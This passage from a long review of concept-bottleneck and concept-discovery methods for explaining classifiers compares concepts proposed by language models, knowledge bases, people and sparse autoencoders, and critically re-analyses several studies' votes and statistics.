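The program stops when every class has its own combination of concepts. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, it stopped after four rounds with nine concepts. The label-free method used about 16 times as many. During those rounds, the program had trouble separating cats from dogs, cars from trucks, and birds from aeroplanes, pairs that people might also confuse in such small photographs.

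This addresses a weakness of LaBo, which requires the user to choose the number of concepts and uses 10,000 for 200 bird species. When both methods used one concept per class, Jiang and colleagues' program was 6.15 points more accurate than LaBo on average, but it was 3.45 points less accurate than a linear probe.

In this method, the program also asks GPT-4o whether each concept is a critical feature of each class, an occasional one, or unrelated. If the answer is "unrelated", the concept can no longer add to the score of that class. When Jiang and colleagues removed this restriction, accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, rose from 74.6% to 77.0%, while their score for interpretability fell from 79.3% to 39.6%. The classifier therefore gained some accuracy by relying on many concepts unrelated to the class, which suggests that a concept score can carry useful information that has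 little to do with the concept's name.

The interpretability score didn't involve people. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo answer multiple-choice questions about whether the concepts that support a class agree with the facts, and whether they identify the right class among similar ones. The veto removes concepts that GPT-4o labels as unrelated to a class, so it is unsurprising that GPT-4-turbo, a closely related model, rated the remaining ones as more accurate. The fall to 39.6% is informative about the classifier, but the 79.3% can't show that people would understand the explanations.

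Requests to language models have become more specific since the GPT-3 methods of 2022, and a language model now does some of the checking. The way concepts are scored has changed less. Jiang and colleagues still use CLIP, and they put the class name back into the text that CLIP compares with the photograph, along with some trainable words that people can't read.

### Adjectives for hate speech

A language model can read text inputs itself, so explaining a text classifier doesn't require a vision-language model. In earlier bottleneck models for text, GPT-4 or ChatGPT proposed free-form concepts such as "personal threats" or "irony or sarcasm". *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) uses only adjectives. Its classifier detects hate speech and counter speech (replies that push back against hate). Social scientists drew up the list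 of more than 200 adjectives, including "degrading", "sarcastic" and "fact-based".

Here the language model scores the concepts. For each adjective, the program prompts Llama, an open model from Meta, with the question of whether the adjective describes the text. The concept score is the probability that Llama's answer begins with "yes". Using this probability instead of a generated answer gives the same score every time. A small network then weights the adjectives and predicts the class.

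The best version of this classifier had an average F1 score of 0.685 across five datasets. The strongest conventional language classifier in the comparison, which has thousands of times as many trainable parameters, scored 0.713. This gap is small for a model whose inputs all have readable names. The rest of the model is less transparent than in LaBo, because the weighted adjectives pass through another hidden layer before the prediction. The explanations list the adjectives with the highest weighted scores, but one of these could in principle count against the predicted class.

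To find out whether the explanations make sense, Labadie-Tamayo et al. sent a questionnaire to 21 colleagues outside the project and got 15 complete responses. Each person saw eight replies to hateful comments, each shown with its predicted type of counter speech and top five adjectives. They rated 42% of the adjectives as relevant, 30% as maybe relevant and 28% as irrelevant.

Relevance ratings varied widely by type of reply. People rated 62% of the adjectives as relevant for replies that cite facts and 51% for those that denounce the comment, but only 30% for humour and 25% for questions. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are generally meaningful. Without a comparison list, such as adjectives picked at random from the same vocabulary, it is hard to say how good the 42% average is. The scores are also not always grounded in the reply that the classifier has to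 label. In one example, Llama gave high scores to "sexist" and "gender discriminatory", which described the earlier comment in the conversation instead.

The adjectives in all these results came from people. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also explored whether a language model could replace the social scientists. They prompted GPT-4o in four rounds to generate adjectives that separate counter speech from other comments. Classification accuracy would be a weak test of these adjectives, because when they trained the classifier on random subsets of the experts' adjectives, its performance on new texts stopped improving noticeably at about 100, regardless of which adjectives were included.

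## Do people prefer GPT-4's concepts to those of a knowledge base or of other people?

In a 2024 study by Barua and colleagues, people usually preferred GPT-4's concepts to those ECII derived from its knowledge base, but they usually preferred other people's concepts to GPT-4's. They chose GPT-4's lists 63% of the time when the alternative was ECII's and 31% of the time when it was a human list. Results varied widely between pairs of scenes, and for some pairs hardly anyone chose GPT-4's list.

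### How the vote worked

Barua and colleagues recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $5 for about 40 minutes' work. After brief training on what counted as a concept and as an explanation, participants answered 50 questions. For each one, they saw two groups of photographs and two lists of seven concepts, and judged which list "better represents what the images in group A have" and those in group B lack.

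Participants had to pick one of two lists and could not declare a tie or reject both. Psychologists call this design a two-alternative forced choice. It avoids a problem with rating scales, where one person's 4 out of 5 may be another person's 3. It also has an obvious baseline, since people who guess will pick each list about half the time. But a choice does not record how much better one list seemed. For example, GPT-4 and ECII tied 43 to 43 on staircases and plazas, which could mean that everyone found the lists equally good or equally bad, or that half the voters strongly preferred one list and half the other.

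The 45 pairs covered 90 kinds of scene. Each pair had three questions (human against ECII, human against GPT-4, and GPT-4 against ECII), for a total of 135. That was too many for one sitting, so each person answered all three questions for 15 of the pairs.

The remaining five questions were catch trials, which check whether people are paying attention. Each paired a human list with words from a random word generator. Barua's team excluded the 35 people who failed more than one, which left 265. The check is fairly good, but someone who clicks at random on all five still has a 19% chance of passing.

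The human and ECII lists came from an earlier study by Widmer and colleagues, *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*. Each human list pooled concepts from three raters, who had each written down 7 to 10, and a random draw filled any remaining places. Both papers call the human lists the gold standard, but one person trying to write the best seven concepts could probably do better.

### The totals

| Comparison | Votes | Share for the first source |
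| --- | --- | --- |
| Human over ECII | 3,282 to 693 | 83% |
| Human over GPT-4 | 2,762 to 1,213 | 69% |
| GPT-4 over ECII | 2,514 to 1,461 | 63% |

Barua and colleagues had predicted this order. Widmer and colleagues had already compared the human lists with ECII's, using the same photographs and lists, and found a human share of 87%. In both studies, the human list won 44 of the 45 pairs, all except pool rooms against driveways. This agreement is good evidence that the votes reflect something stable about the lists and not just the preferences of one group of participants.

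### From votes to scores

To place the three sources on one scale, Barua and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a score θᵢ, called its ability, and assumes that the probability of i winning against j is

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Dividing this by the probability that j wins gives the odds, and taking the natural logarithm leaves a simple difference:

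ln [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = θᵢ − θⱼ

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so the analyst can fix one score at any value, and Barua's team set ECII's to 0.

The totals give these log odds:

- Human over ECII: ln(3,282 / 693) ≈ 1.56
- Human over GPT-4: ln(2,762 / 1,213) ≈ 0.82
- GPT-4 over ECII: ln(2,514 / 1,461) ≈ 0.54

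If a single scale described the votes perfectly, the distances from ECII to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to the human lists would add up to the distance from ECII to the human lists. They add up to just under 1.4, a little short of the 1.56 between ECII and the human lists. Fitting the model to these totals means finding the scores that make the actual votes most probable, which are about 1.47 for the human lists and 0.59 for GPT-4's. With those scores, the model predicts that the human lists win 81% of votes against ECII and 71% against GPT-4, and that GPT-4 wins 64% against ECII. Each prediction is within about two percentage points of the real figure, so one scale describes the totals well.

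The paper reports higher scores, 1.77 for the human lists and 0.724 for GPT-4's, because Barua's team fitted the model to each pair of scenes separately and then averaged the 45 results. Log odds grow quickly as a vote becomes one-sided, so averaging them gives a different result from pooling the votes first. Suppose a list wins 50% of the votes in one pair and 95% in another. Its log odds are 0 and 2.94, which average 1.47. Pooling the votes gives 72.5%, which has log odds of only 0.97. Lopsided pairs raise the published averages in the same way, such as creeks against basements, where the human list scored 4.46.

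A score also depends on all three votes for a pair, so a list can win the direct vote against another and still score lower. On garages against hallways, GPT-4's list beat ECII's by 46 votes to 42 but scored −0.09, slightly below ECII's zero, because it got only 29 of 88 votes against the human list, where ECII's list got 39. The direct votes are easier to interpret as a measure of which list people prefer.

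### Results by pair

| Comparison | Pairs won | Pairs lost | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 against ECII | 31 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-4 against human | 8 | 36 | 1 |
| Human against ECII | 44 | 1 | 0 |

About 88 people voted on each question. If they had all tossed coins, the two lists would have finished within 18 votes of each other about 95% of the time. GPT-4's list beat ECII's by more than that in 27 pairs of classes and lost by more than that in 10, with the other 8 too close to call. Chance therefore doesn't explain most of GPT-4's losses. Only 11 of 90 people chose its list over ECII's for hotel rooms against cockpits, while 88 of 90 did for creeks against basements. Someone who asks GPT-4 to describe a single pair of classes therefore has a good chance of getting a list that people like less than one from ECII, a much simpler program.

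GPT-4's list beat the human one on eight of the 45 scenes, including all four stores (bookstore, shoe store, supermarket and bakery). Tags such as "shopping carts" and "register" make a store easy to recognise without seeing it, so GPT-4 may have lost little there by not having the photographs. This explanation is only a hunch formed after looking through the results, and GPT-4 won on the bookstore by a single vote.

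The quality of ECII's lists varied too. Widmer and colleagues compared them with semi-random lists, made by running ECII on shuffled photographs, and in four pairs ECII's real lists did no better. GPT-4's lists easily beat ECII's in three of these, on gymnasiums, valleys and courthouses, so part of GPT-4's success came against very weak lists. In the fourth, museums against youth hostels, people split 49 to 51 between ECII's list and the semi-random one, yet they preferred ECII's list to GPT-4's by 65 to 23. People might well have preferred the semi-random list to GPT-4's, but nobody was asked to compare the two.

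Most of the pairs also contrast very different places, such as a conference room and a waterfall. Few contain scenes that a classifier might confuse, and the results for those are mixed. For dining rooms and kitchens, GPT-4's list beat ECII's by 53 to 33 and almost tied with the human list, 42 to 44. For mountains and coasts, it lost to ECII's list by 32 to 54 and to the human list by 19 to 67. An engineer is more likely to need an explanation for similar classes than for very different ones, so it is unfortunate that the study has so little evidence on them.

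### A bakery and a beauty salon

Barua and colleagues discuss one clear success and one clear failure for GPT-4.

| | Bakery v. apartment building | Beauty salon v. forest path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human over ECII | 63 to 21 | 63 to 25 |
| Human over GPT-4 | 21 to 63 | 69 to 19 |
| GPT-4 over ECII | 72 to 12 | 22 to 66 |
| Human score | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 score | 1.98 | −0.86 |

Barua's team think GPT-4's list won for the bakery because it captured the whole scene, while ECII's list named only objects and the human list included the irrelevant "woman". The Bradley-Terry scores fit the votes between GPT-4 and the human list well. GPT-4's score is higher by 1.98 − 0.99 = 0.99, which corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, and it won 75% of the votes.

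GPT-4's wording may also have helped. All seven of its bakery concepts are two-word phrases, while all seven human ones are single words. "Bread shelf" gives a more definite picture than "bread", even if both describe the same thing. The study did not control for length, so it is hard to know whether people liked GPT-4's choice of concepts or its more descriptive phrasing.

GPT-4's list for the beauty salon contained one obvious mistake, "public transport", and the other six concepts were weak too. "Furniture", "interior decor" and "building structures" correctly distinguish the salon from the forest path, but they would also distinguish almost any furnished room from it. Only "personal care items" suggests a salon. ECII's list included "hair dryer" and "swivel chair", and the human list included the name of the place.

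This leaves two explanations for the loss: one concept was false, and the rest were vague. Barua and colleagues say that where GPT-4's lists fell short, the usual reason was concepts unrelated to the images. They print no other losing list, so readers have little to check this claim against. One could test whether the false concept caused this loss by replacing "public transport" with a true but equally vague concept and repeating the vote.

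### What the preference is evidence of

People voted for GPT-4's lists more often than ECII's as descriptions of the difference between two groups of photographs. Barua and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's concepts are "more comprehensible to humans" than ECII's, which is a broader claim than the votes support.

A person can understand a concept and still vote against it. "Wall" and "floor" are easy to understand, but they are poor answers for the bakery because apartment buildings have walls and floors too. "Public transport" is also easy to understand, but it is wrong for a beauty salon. A vote against a list may therefore reflect its accuracy, relevance or wording rather than how hard it is to understand.

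A more serious problem is that the lists did not explain a real classifier. The paper describes the task as scene classification by a logistic regression, but the 45 pairs come from the first experiment by Widmer and colleagues, who state that its classifier was "merely hypothetical". The groups followed ADE20K's scene categories. The logistic regression belonged to their second experiment, which used different photographs. The participants in the 2024 study were therefore comparing the lists only as descriptions of photographs.

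A concept like "bakery shop" describes very well what group A has that group B lacks, but it is nearly circular as an explanation of why a classifier chose the label "bakery". The human lists also contained scene names, which ECII could not supply, so people may have preferred the human and GPT-4 lists to ECII's partly because those lists named the scene. On supermarkets, GPT-4's list, which opened with the exact name, beat a human list containing "grocery", "market" and "store" by 59 to 24. A vote on lists without scene names would show how much of the advantage remains.

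Widmer and colleagues had already tried a test in which participants' answers could be right or wrong. In their second experiment, a logistic regression predicted from object tags whether a photograph belonged to a given category, such as kitchens. They then grouped the photographs by whether the classifier had been right, so one group might contain photographs it had wrongly accepted as kitchens and the other might contain those it had correctly rejected. ECII and three human raters produced lists describing what set one group apart. Each of 100 participants saw two groups and one list at a time, and chose which group the list described.

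The measure was discriminability, or d′, which separates ability from a habit of favouring one answer. A d′ of 0 means guessing. For someone with no such habit, 2 corresponds to about 84% correct and 4 to about 98%. In the four kinds of comparison, d′ was between 1.7 and 2.1 with ECII's lists and between 3.1 and 15.3 with the human lists. The 15.3 shouldn't be taken literally, since performance is almost perfect well below it. Participants also leaned towards answering "group A", more strongly with the human lists.

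People had voted heavily against ECII's lists, yet here they could use such lists to identify the right group most of the time. However, Widmer's team had removed ECII's most abstract concepts for this experiment, so the lists were somewhat better than its ordinary output. Barua and colleagues report no comparable test of GPT-4's lists. It is quite possible that people would do better with them than with ECII's, but the preference votes can't establish that. For a bakery and an apartment building, any of the three lists would probably be enough to pick out the right group.

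### Were the comparisons fair?

The comparison between GPT-4 and ECII is the fairest of the three because both worked from object tags. The comparison between GPT-4 and people is less fair because GPT-4 had only the tags, which do not convey how large an object looks, how things are arranged, or what the place feels like. A rater would also have seen that there was no tram in the beauty salon. The 69% preference for human lists therefore reflects both how well each source chooses concepts and how much information each had about the images.

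The order of the concepts may have favoured GPT-4. Widmer and colleagues put every list in alphabetical order so that they would look alike, but the GPT-4 lists in the later paper are not alphabetical. On the survey screen for supermarkets, GPT-4's list opens with "Supermarket", while the human list opens with "Aisle". A strong first item could sway someone reading quickly, and these participants had 50 questions to answer in about 40 minutes. The later paper does not measure the effect, which may be small.

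The vote covered only one GPT-4 list per pair, and the model was set to answer with some randomness. Running the same prompt again could produce a list without "public transport", or one with a different mistake. Measuring how much GPT-4's output varies would require several lists for each pair, because more votes on the same 45 lists would not show that variation.

### Checking the numbers

The paper's participant counts do not add up. It reports that 253 people failed no catch trials, 22 failed one and 35 failed more than one, a total of 310, but there were only 300 participants. Each comparison has 3,975 votes, which is 15 pairs for each of 265 people, and 265 is the number left after removing the 35 who failed more than one trial from the 300. The error must therefore be in the 253 or the 22, and it does not affect the results.

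Barua and colleagues excluded 35 people, while Widmer and colleagues had excluded only 4 out of 300 under the same rule, so the later participants seem to have been less attentive. If all 35 were clicking at random, we would expect about eight others who did the same to have passed the check by luck, or 3% of the people in the analysis. Random answers pull every percentage towards 50%, so the real preferences may be slightly stronger than the reported ones. Eight such people would explain only about one point of the drop from 87% to 83% in the preference for human lists over ECII's. Barua and colleagues attribute the drop to variation between participants, which seems reasonable.

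Their statistical test has a flaw. They compared the three sources with an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than expected from the scatter within the groups. They included ECII's scores as one of the groups, but those scores have no scatter because the analysts set them all to zero. The published F statistic of about 46 can be reproduced from the reported means and standard deviations only by counting the 45 zeros as a group.

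A simpler test avoids this. It takes GPT-4's 45 scores and asks whether their average differs from zero. The scores have a mean of 0.724 and a standard deviation of 1.16, so

t = 0.724 / (1.16 / √45) ≈ 4.2

If GPT-4's lists were no better than ECII's on average, a value this far from zero would occur in well under one in a thousand such studies. Applying the same test to the gap between the human and GPT-4 scores in each pair gives a t of about 6.6. Counting only wins also favours GPT-4 over ECII, by 31 to 12. If the two sources were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.5% of the time. The flaw in the published test therefore does not change the ranking.

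These tests treat the pair of scenes as the unit of analysis. This is more cautious than treating the 3,975 votes in each comparison as independent, because the same 265 people cast all of them and about 88 people judged each pair of lists. The tests can't establish whether the result holds for other prompts, other kinds of images or other language models.

### Has anyone repeated it?

As of October 2026, no known study has repeated this vote with a language model from 2025 or 2026. The study is therefore evidence about GPT-4 as it was when Barua and colleagues ran their prompts. They describe the version only as the latest, but their university's ethics office cleared the project in September 2023.

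Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, report the same comparison as the 2024 study, with the same totals, the same results for all 45 pairs and the same participant counts, which add up to 310. They describe the journal article as an extended merger of several conference papers, including the 2024 study. It adds no new votes, so the two publications should count as one piece of evidence.

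Barua and Hitzler, two of the original researchers, have since worked on a different problem. In *Description Logic Concept Learning using Large Language Models* (2025), they translate examples and background knowledge into ordinary language, then have language models use them to write full logical expressions. This is closer to what concept induction was designed to do than listing seven phrases. The abstract doesn't mention asking people which expressions they prefer.

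Repeating the vote would be fairly cheap, because the original cost about $1,500 in payments to participants and Barua's team have put their questionnaires and responses online. A newer model could look at the photographs itself, which would remove the human raters' main advantage and probably most mistakes like "public transport". Such a model would probably do better against the human lists than GPT-4 did, but this is a guess until someone repeats the vote.

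Even a clear preference for one source's concepts would not show that they describe a classifier. In a 2024 summary of her doctoral research, Barua warns of a possible trade-off in which the concepts that work well for people do not always describe what a neuron responds to.

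## How do language models' concepts compare with concepts discovered in the classifier?

Unlike the other three sources, unsupervised discovery starts from the classifier's own activations. The patterns it finds occur in the classifier, but some have no obvious name.

### Clusters and factors

ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, finds patterns by clustering image segments. Each segment can belong to only one cluster, so a segment that shows a loaf in a basket can't be grouped with both loaves and baskets.

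Factorising the activations allows mixtures. The analyst puts the activations of many image patches into a table A, with one row per patch and one column per neuron, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ U · V

Each row of V is a concept, represented as a direction in the space of activations. Each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one patch. With 1,000 patches, 512 neurons and ten concepts, A has 512,000 entries, but U and V together have only 15,120, so the factorisation has to reuse a few patterns many times. Clustering is the special case in which each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative amounts, so it might describe a patch as three parts loaf minus two parts ceiling. Non-negative factorisation doesn't allow negative amounts, so it can only add concepts together.

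It is hard to check whether such methods find the right patterns, because nobody knows in advance which patterns a network has learned. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore tested methods on artificial images of 15 shapes. Combinations of five shapes determined the class, and the other ten were noise. They measured each concept's completeness (how well it covers its shape across the images) and purity (whether it covers only that shape). BotCL in the table is their own method, which learns its concepts while it learns to classify. Each method had 15 concepts.

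| Method | Completeness | Purity | Classification accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE | 0.614 | 0.221 | not applicable |
| PCA | 0.432 | 0.162 | 64.5% |
| Clustering of activations (k-means) | 0.816 | 0.978 | 74.7% |
| BotCL | 0.925 | 0.744 | 99.8% |

In Wang and colleagues' tests on simple shapes, the purest concepts did not produce the most accurate classifier. Clustering found almost perfectly pure concepts, but a classifier that used them was wrong a quarter of the time. BotCL's concepts often covered several shapes at once, yet classification based on them was nearly perfect. Wang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and the ranking could well be different for photographs.

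### Sparse autoencoders

Most of the recent work uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. They address a problem with single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that networks learn more concepts than they have neurons, so an autoencoder often has more features than the layer has neurons.

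*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses a standard version. The encoder turns the activations a into feature values h, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation â:

h = ReLU(W₁(a − b) + c)

â = W₂h + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b and c are constants learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises, on average over the images,

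‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by a chosen constant λ, and it penalises the use of many features.

In an invented example, a layer has two neurons, and a photograph of a bakery gives the activations (3, 4). The autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The constants are zero and λ is 0.1.

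| Feature values | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 0, 4, 0 | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows both reproduce the activations exactly, but the last row has a lower total because it uses only one feature. If many bakery photographs have activations in that direction, training will tend to keep a feature for it.

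On photographs of 200 bird species, the autoencoder in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* had 512 features, of which about eight were active at a time. On ImageNet it had 8,192, with about 39 active. When the autoencoder's rebuilt activations replaced the real ones, the classifiers kept about 98% of their accuracy on birds and 97% on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the features together contain most of what the classifier needs, but little evidence about any single feature. No single setting worked for every dataset, and the researchers also had to look through images to judge whether the features seemed interpretable.

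### What is this a picture of?

The third feature in the example is the direction (0.6, 0.8), which people can't interpret from the numbers alone. Instead, they examine the images that activate it most and look for what those images have in common.

Concepts discovered in a classifier are sometimes easy to name. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) built the Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM), a classifier that learns its own concepts. On very small photographs in ten classes, one concept grouped horses and another grouped trucks. But a third grouped animals and objects against dark backgrounds, and it was one of the main concepts behind a correct "cat" label. A person who saw only a few of its images could easily name it after the animals. A language model asked to describe cats would be unlikely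 to propose dark backgrounds, which is a good reason to look inside the classifier.

A concept can also represent something missing from an image. On handwritten digits, one of BotCL's concepts seemed to respond to the absence of a stroke that would close a circle. Wang and colleagues tested this by switching the concept off for a 7 and having the network redraw the digit. The redrawn 7 had a circle at the top and looked more like a 9. Looking at the images that most activated the concept would probably not have been enough to confirm this.

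Wang and colleagues also asked people to name BotCL's concepts. BotCL marks the region of each image where it finds a concept. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at these regions and chose fitting phrases from a fixed list, or "none of them". There were 20 workers for each digit concept and 30 for each bird concept. For comparison, other workers saw random scribbles or regions that the researchers had marked by hand.

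| Measure | BotCL | Marked by hand | Random scribbles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits: found something consistent | 82.5% | 100% | 12.2% |
| Digits: pairs of answers that matched | 58.1% | 83.8% | 16.3% |
| Digits: overlap between concepts (lower is better) | 0.199 | 0.071 | 0.438 |
| Birds: found something consistent | 87.4% | 94.9% | 21.2% |
| Birds: pairs of answers that matched | 53.0% | 59.5% | 19.8% |
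| Birds: overlap between concepts (lower is better) | 0.549 | 0.512 | 0.574 |

People nearly always saw a common element in the bird regions, but two people chose the same phrases only about half the time. Regions marked by hand did only slightly better, so part of the disagreement must come from the phrases or from the difficulty of describing birds. Wang and colleagues consider the results close to manual annotation on every measure, but the overlap between the bird concepts doesn't support this well, since BotCL's score is closer to that of the random scribbles. Choosing from a list is also easier than thinking of a name, so these 2023 results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is.

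De Santis and colleagues set their participants harder tasks. They recruited 72 people, mostly men and mostly in their twenties, and gave each of them 18 questions, half about LCBM and half about BotCL. There were three kinds of question:

- In the intruder task, participants saw five images and had to find the one that did not belong to the concept. Guessing would succeed about 20% of the time.
- In the completion task, they saw four images of a concept and had to choose another that belonged with them.
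- In the naming task, they wrote one or two words for a set of images, or "no pattern".

LCBM did better on all three. Its accuracy lead over BotCL was up to 25% for intruders and up to 64% for completion. The names people gave to LCBM's concepts were up to 0.35 more alike, as scored by a program that measures how similar two phrases are in meaning. These are the best cases, and the typical advantage was presumably smaller.

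Participants can find the intruder without knowing the concept. In De Santis and colleagues' sample question, the intruder is the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so two participants could both answer correctly but have different ideas of what the other four images have in common. The naming task more directly tests whether people recognize the concept, although they can agree on a wrong name.

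The study left out concepts from language models. De Santis and colleagues did compare LCBM with the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, which normally gets its concepts from a language model, but they did so without participants. They used the F1 score to measure how well each model's concept scores matched existing human annotations. On birds, LCBM scored 0.55 and the label-free model scored 0.45. Both scored 0.58 on skin lesions. The largest gap was on odd and even handwritten digits, where LCBM scored 0.88 and the label-free model scored 0.52.

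The digits are informative because the right concepts are obviously the digits themselves. Where they knew the concepts, De Santis and colleagues gave CLIP captions such as "this image contains the digit 4". The label-free model therefore probably fell behind because CLIP recognised the digits badly, and a better list of concepts would probably not have helped. LCBM could detect the digits reliably but did not label them with names. De Santis and colleagues matched its concepts to the annotations afterwards, which is impossible without annotations.

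LCBM also trades some transparency for accuracy. Each concept passes the rest of the network a score and 128 numbers that set the concept's weight separately for each image. A person who knows that a concept means "wing" still doesn't know why wings counted for more in one photograph than in another.

### Discover first, name afterwards

Several newer methods leave the naming to a program.

Discover-then-Name (Rao et al., 2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image activations and uses its features directly as the concepts of a bottleneck model. It names each feature with the text whose CLIP vector lies closest to the feature's direction. This takes little compute and needs no language model, but it works only for CLIP, and the nearest available text may describe the feature poorly. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* points out that the names can even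 describe things that are not visible.

That paper's own method, M-CBM, can start from any trained image classifier. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images, names each feature of the autoencoder after receiving ten images that strongly activate the feature and ten that do not. Half of the inactive images are chosen to look similar to the active ones, so that GPT-4.1 has to find what separates them. Highlights mark the regions that matter most in the active images, and the instructions forbid class names. A further step merges names with nearly the same meaning.

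The researchers treat each name as a hypothesis about the feature, so they have GPT-4.1 mark the named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images and train a new layer to predict those marks. This makes the concept scores follow the names more closely but moves them away from the features the autoencoder found. If GPT-4.1 misnames a feature, the new layer learns the misnamed concept. For skin lesions, some names referred to skin tone, and the researchers think this was because GPT-4.1 read too much into the highlighting.

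In a test on bird photographs, GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels 65.9% of the time when given only a concept's name, and 69.5% when also given 25 example images. The labels contain many errors, so the absolute figures mean little, but the difference suggests that examples carry information that a phrase such as "rufous crown" does not.

The paper compares M-CBM with several other bottleneck models, including the label-free model and VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to find a language model's proposed concepts in images. The table gives results for the 200 bird species. Its VLG-CBM results come from a version that looks for every concept in every image, because the original links concepts to classes in advance. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted each model until five concepts, on average, accounted for at least 95% of a class score.

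| Model | Source of concepts | Number of concepts | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-free model | language model | 208 | 58.1% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | language model | 535 | 69.1% |
| Discover-then-Name (better of two versions) | discovery in CLIP | 4,096 | 48.1% |
| M-CBM | discovery in the classifier | 278 | 73.7% |
| Original classifier | none | none | 76.7% |

M-CBM comes closest to the original classifier, but Discover-then-Name also uses discovered concepts and comes last, so discovery alone doesn't explain M-CBM's result. Discover-then-Name takes its features from CLIP, which learned from general internet images, while M-CBM takes them from a network trained on these birds. Discovery doesn't guarantee a short list of concepts either. The label-free model has fewer concepts than M-CBM, and Discover-then-Name has about 15 times as many.

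The advantage also depends on keeping explanations short. M-CBM leads the label-free model by 15.6 percentage points when about five concepts account for a class score, but by only 3.1 points on average across limits from five to 30 concepts. Language-model concepts can therefore support fairly accurate predictions, but each prediction needs more of them.

The paper also measures how well each model recognises its own concepts, using the chance that the model scores an image with the concept higher than one without it. Guessing would give 50%. On birds, M-CBM averaged 90% and the modified VLG-CBM 62%. This fits the expectation that concepts that start in the network's activations should be easier for the network to recognise. It is not conclusive, because GPT-4.1 labelled M-CBM's concepts and the object detector labelled VLG-CBM's, so worse labels may explain part of the gap. For skin lesions,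 the language model's lists also included "warm to the touch" and "medical report", which no classifier could find in the images.

### Keeping only a few concepts

Even a few hundred concepts are a lot for a person to check. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, build a bottleneck model by adding one concept at a time. Two of them had also worked on Discover-then-Name. Their method starts with a large pool of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder and an ordinary classifier that serves as the teacher. It then repeats these steps:

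1. It finds the images on which the small model's output differs most from the teacher's.
2. In those images, it finds regions that matter to the teacher and not yet to the small model.
3. Among the features active in those regions, it adds the one that accounts for most of the remaining difference.

For example, the method added a concept for toothed chains in one round, which helped the small model recognise chainsaws, and one for small spheres in a later round, which helped it recognise golf balls. The process stops when the small model is nearly as accurate as the teacher or when adding concepts no longer helps.

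| Dataset | Concepts kept | Difference in accuracy from the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 easily distinguished classes | 34 | +0.3 points |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 |
| 15 types of machine | 110 | +0.3 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 |

More classes do not always require more concepts. Seven kinds of skin lesion needed 447 concepts, while 102 kinds of flower needed 166. Stammer and colleagues attribute the difference to a difficult task and a weak teacher.

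Single predictions use even fewer concepts, because the model goes through them in the order the method added them and stops once it is confident enough. It needed two concepts to be 90% confident that a photograph showed a gorilla, and 14 to be 95% confident that another showed a polar bear.

Stammer and colleagues also measured consistency, meaning the similarity in content among the images that most strongly activate a concept. They compared AnyBottle with four other models, including the label-free model and Discover-then-Name, on six datasets, and AnyBottle was more consistent in 22 of the 24 comparisons. When they selected from the discovered features at random instead of using their own method, AnyBottle needed 231 concepts on average instead of 145, and consistency fell from 0.362 to 0.272.

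One program computed these consistency scores and another named the concepts, with no human participants in the study. The naming program runs experiments, such as editing an image to test whether a feature follows colour or shape. This is more careful than picking the nearest text, and it becomes practical when there are only a few dozen features. Stammer and colleagues still recommend that people check the names, which nobody had done systematically. They also warn that the small model copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognises boats by the water, the concept for water will remain because it helps to match the teacher.

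### The closest comparison with a language model

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, asked people to judge discovered concepts and language-model concepts in the same survey. Their method, PCBM-ReD, also starts with a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image activations. A vision-language model from Meta describes the 20 images that most strongly activate each feature, and DeepSeek-V3, a language model, turns the descriptions into ten candidate concepts. DeepSeek-V3 then rates every candidate from 1 to 10, and the method keeps only those rated above 6.

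PCBM-ReD selects a set of the remaining concepts to rebuild CLIP's image vectors as accurately as possible. It then rebuilds each image's vector as a weighted sum of the concepts' text vectors. The weights are the concept scores, and a linear layer predicts the class from the rebuilt vector.

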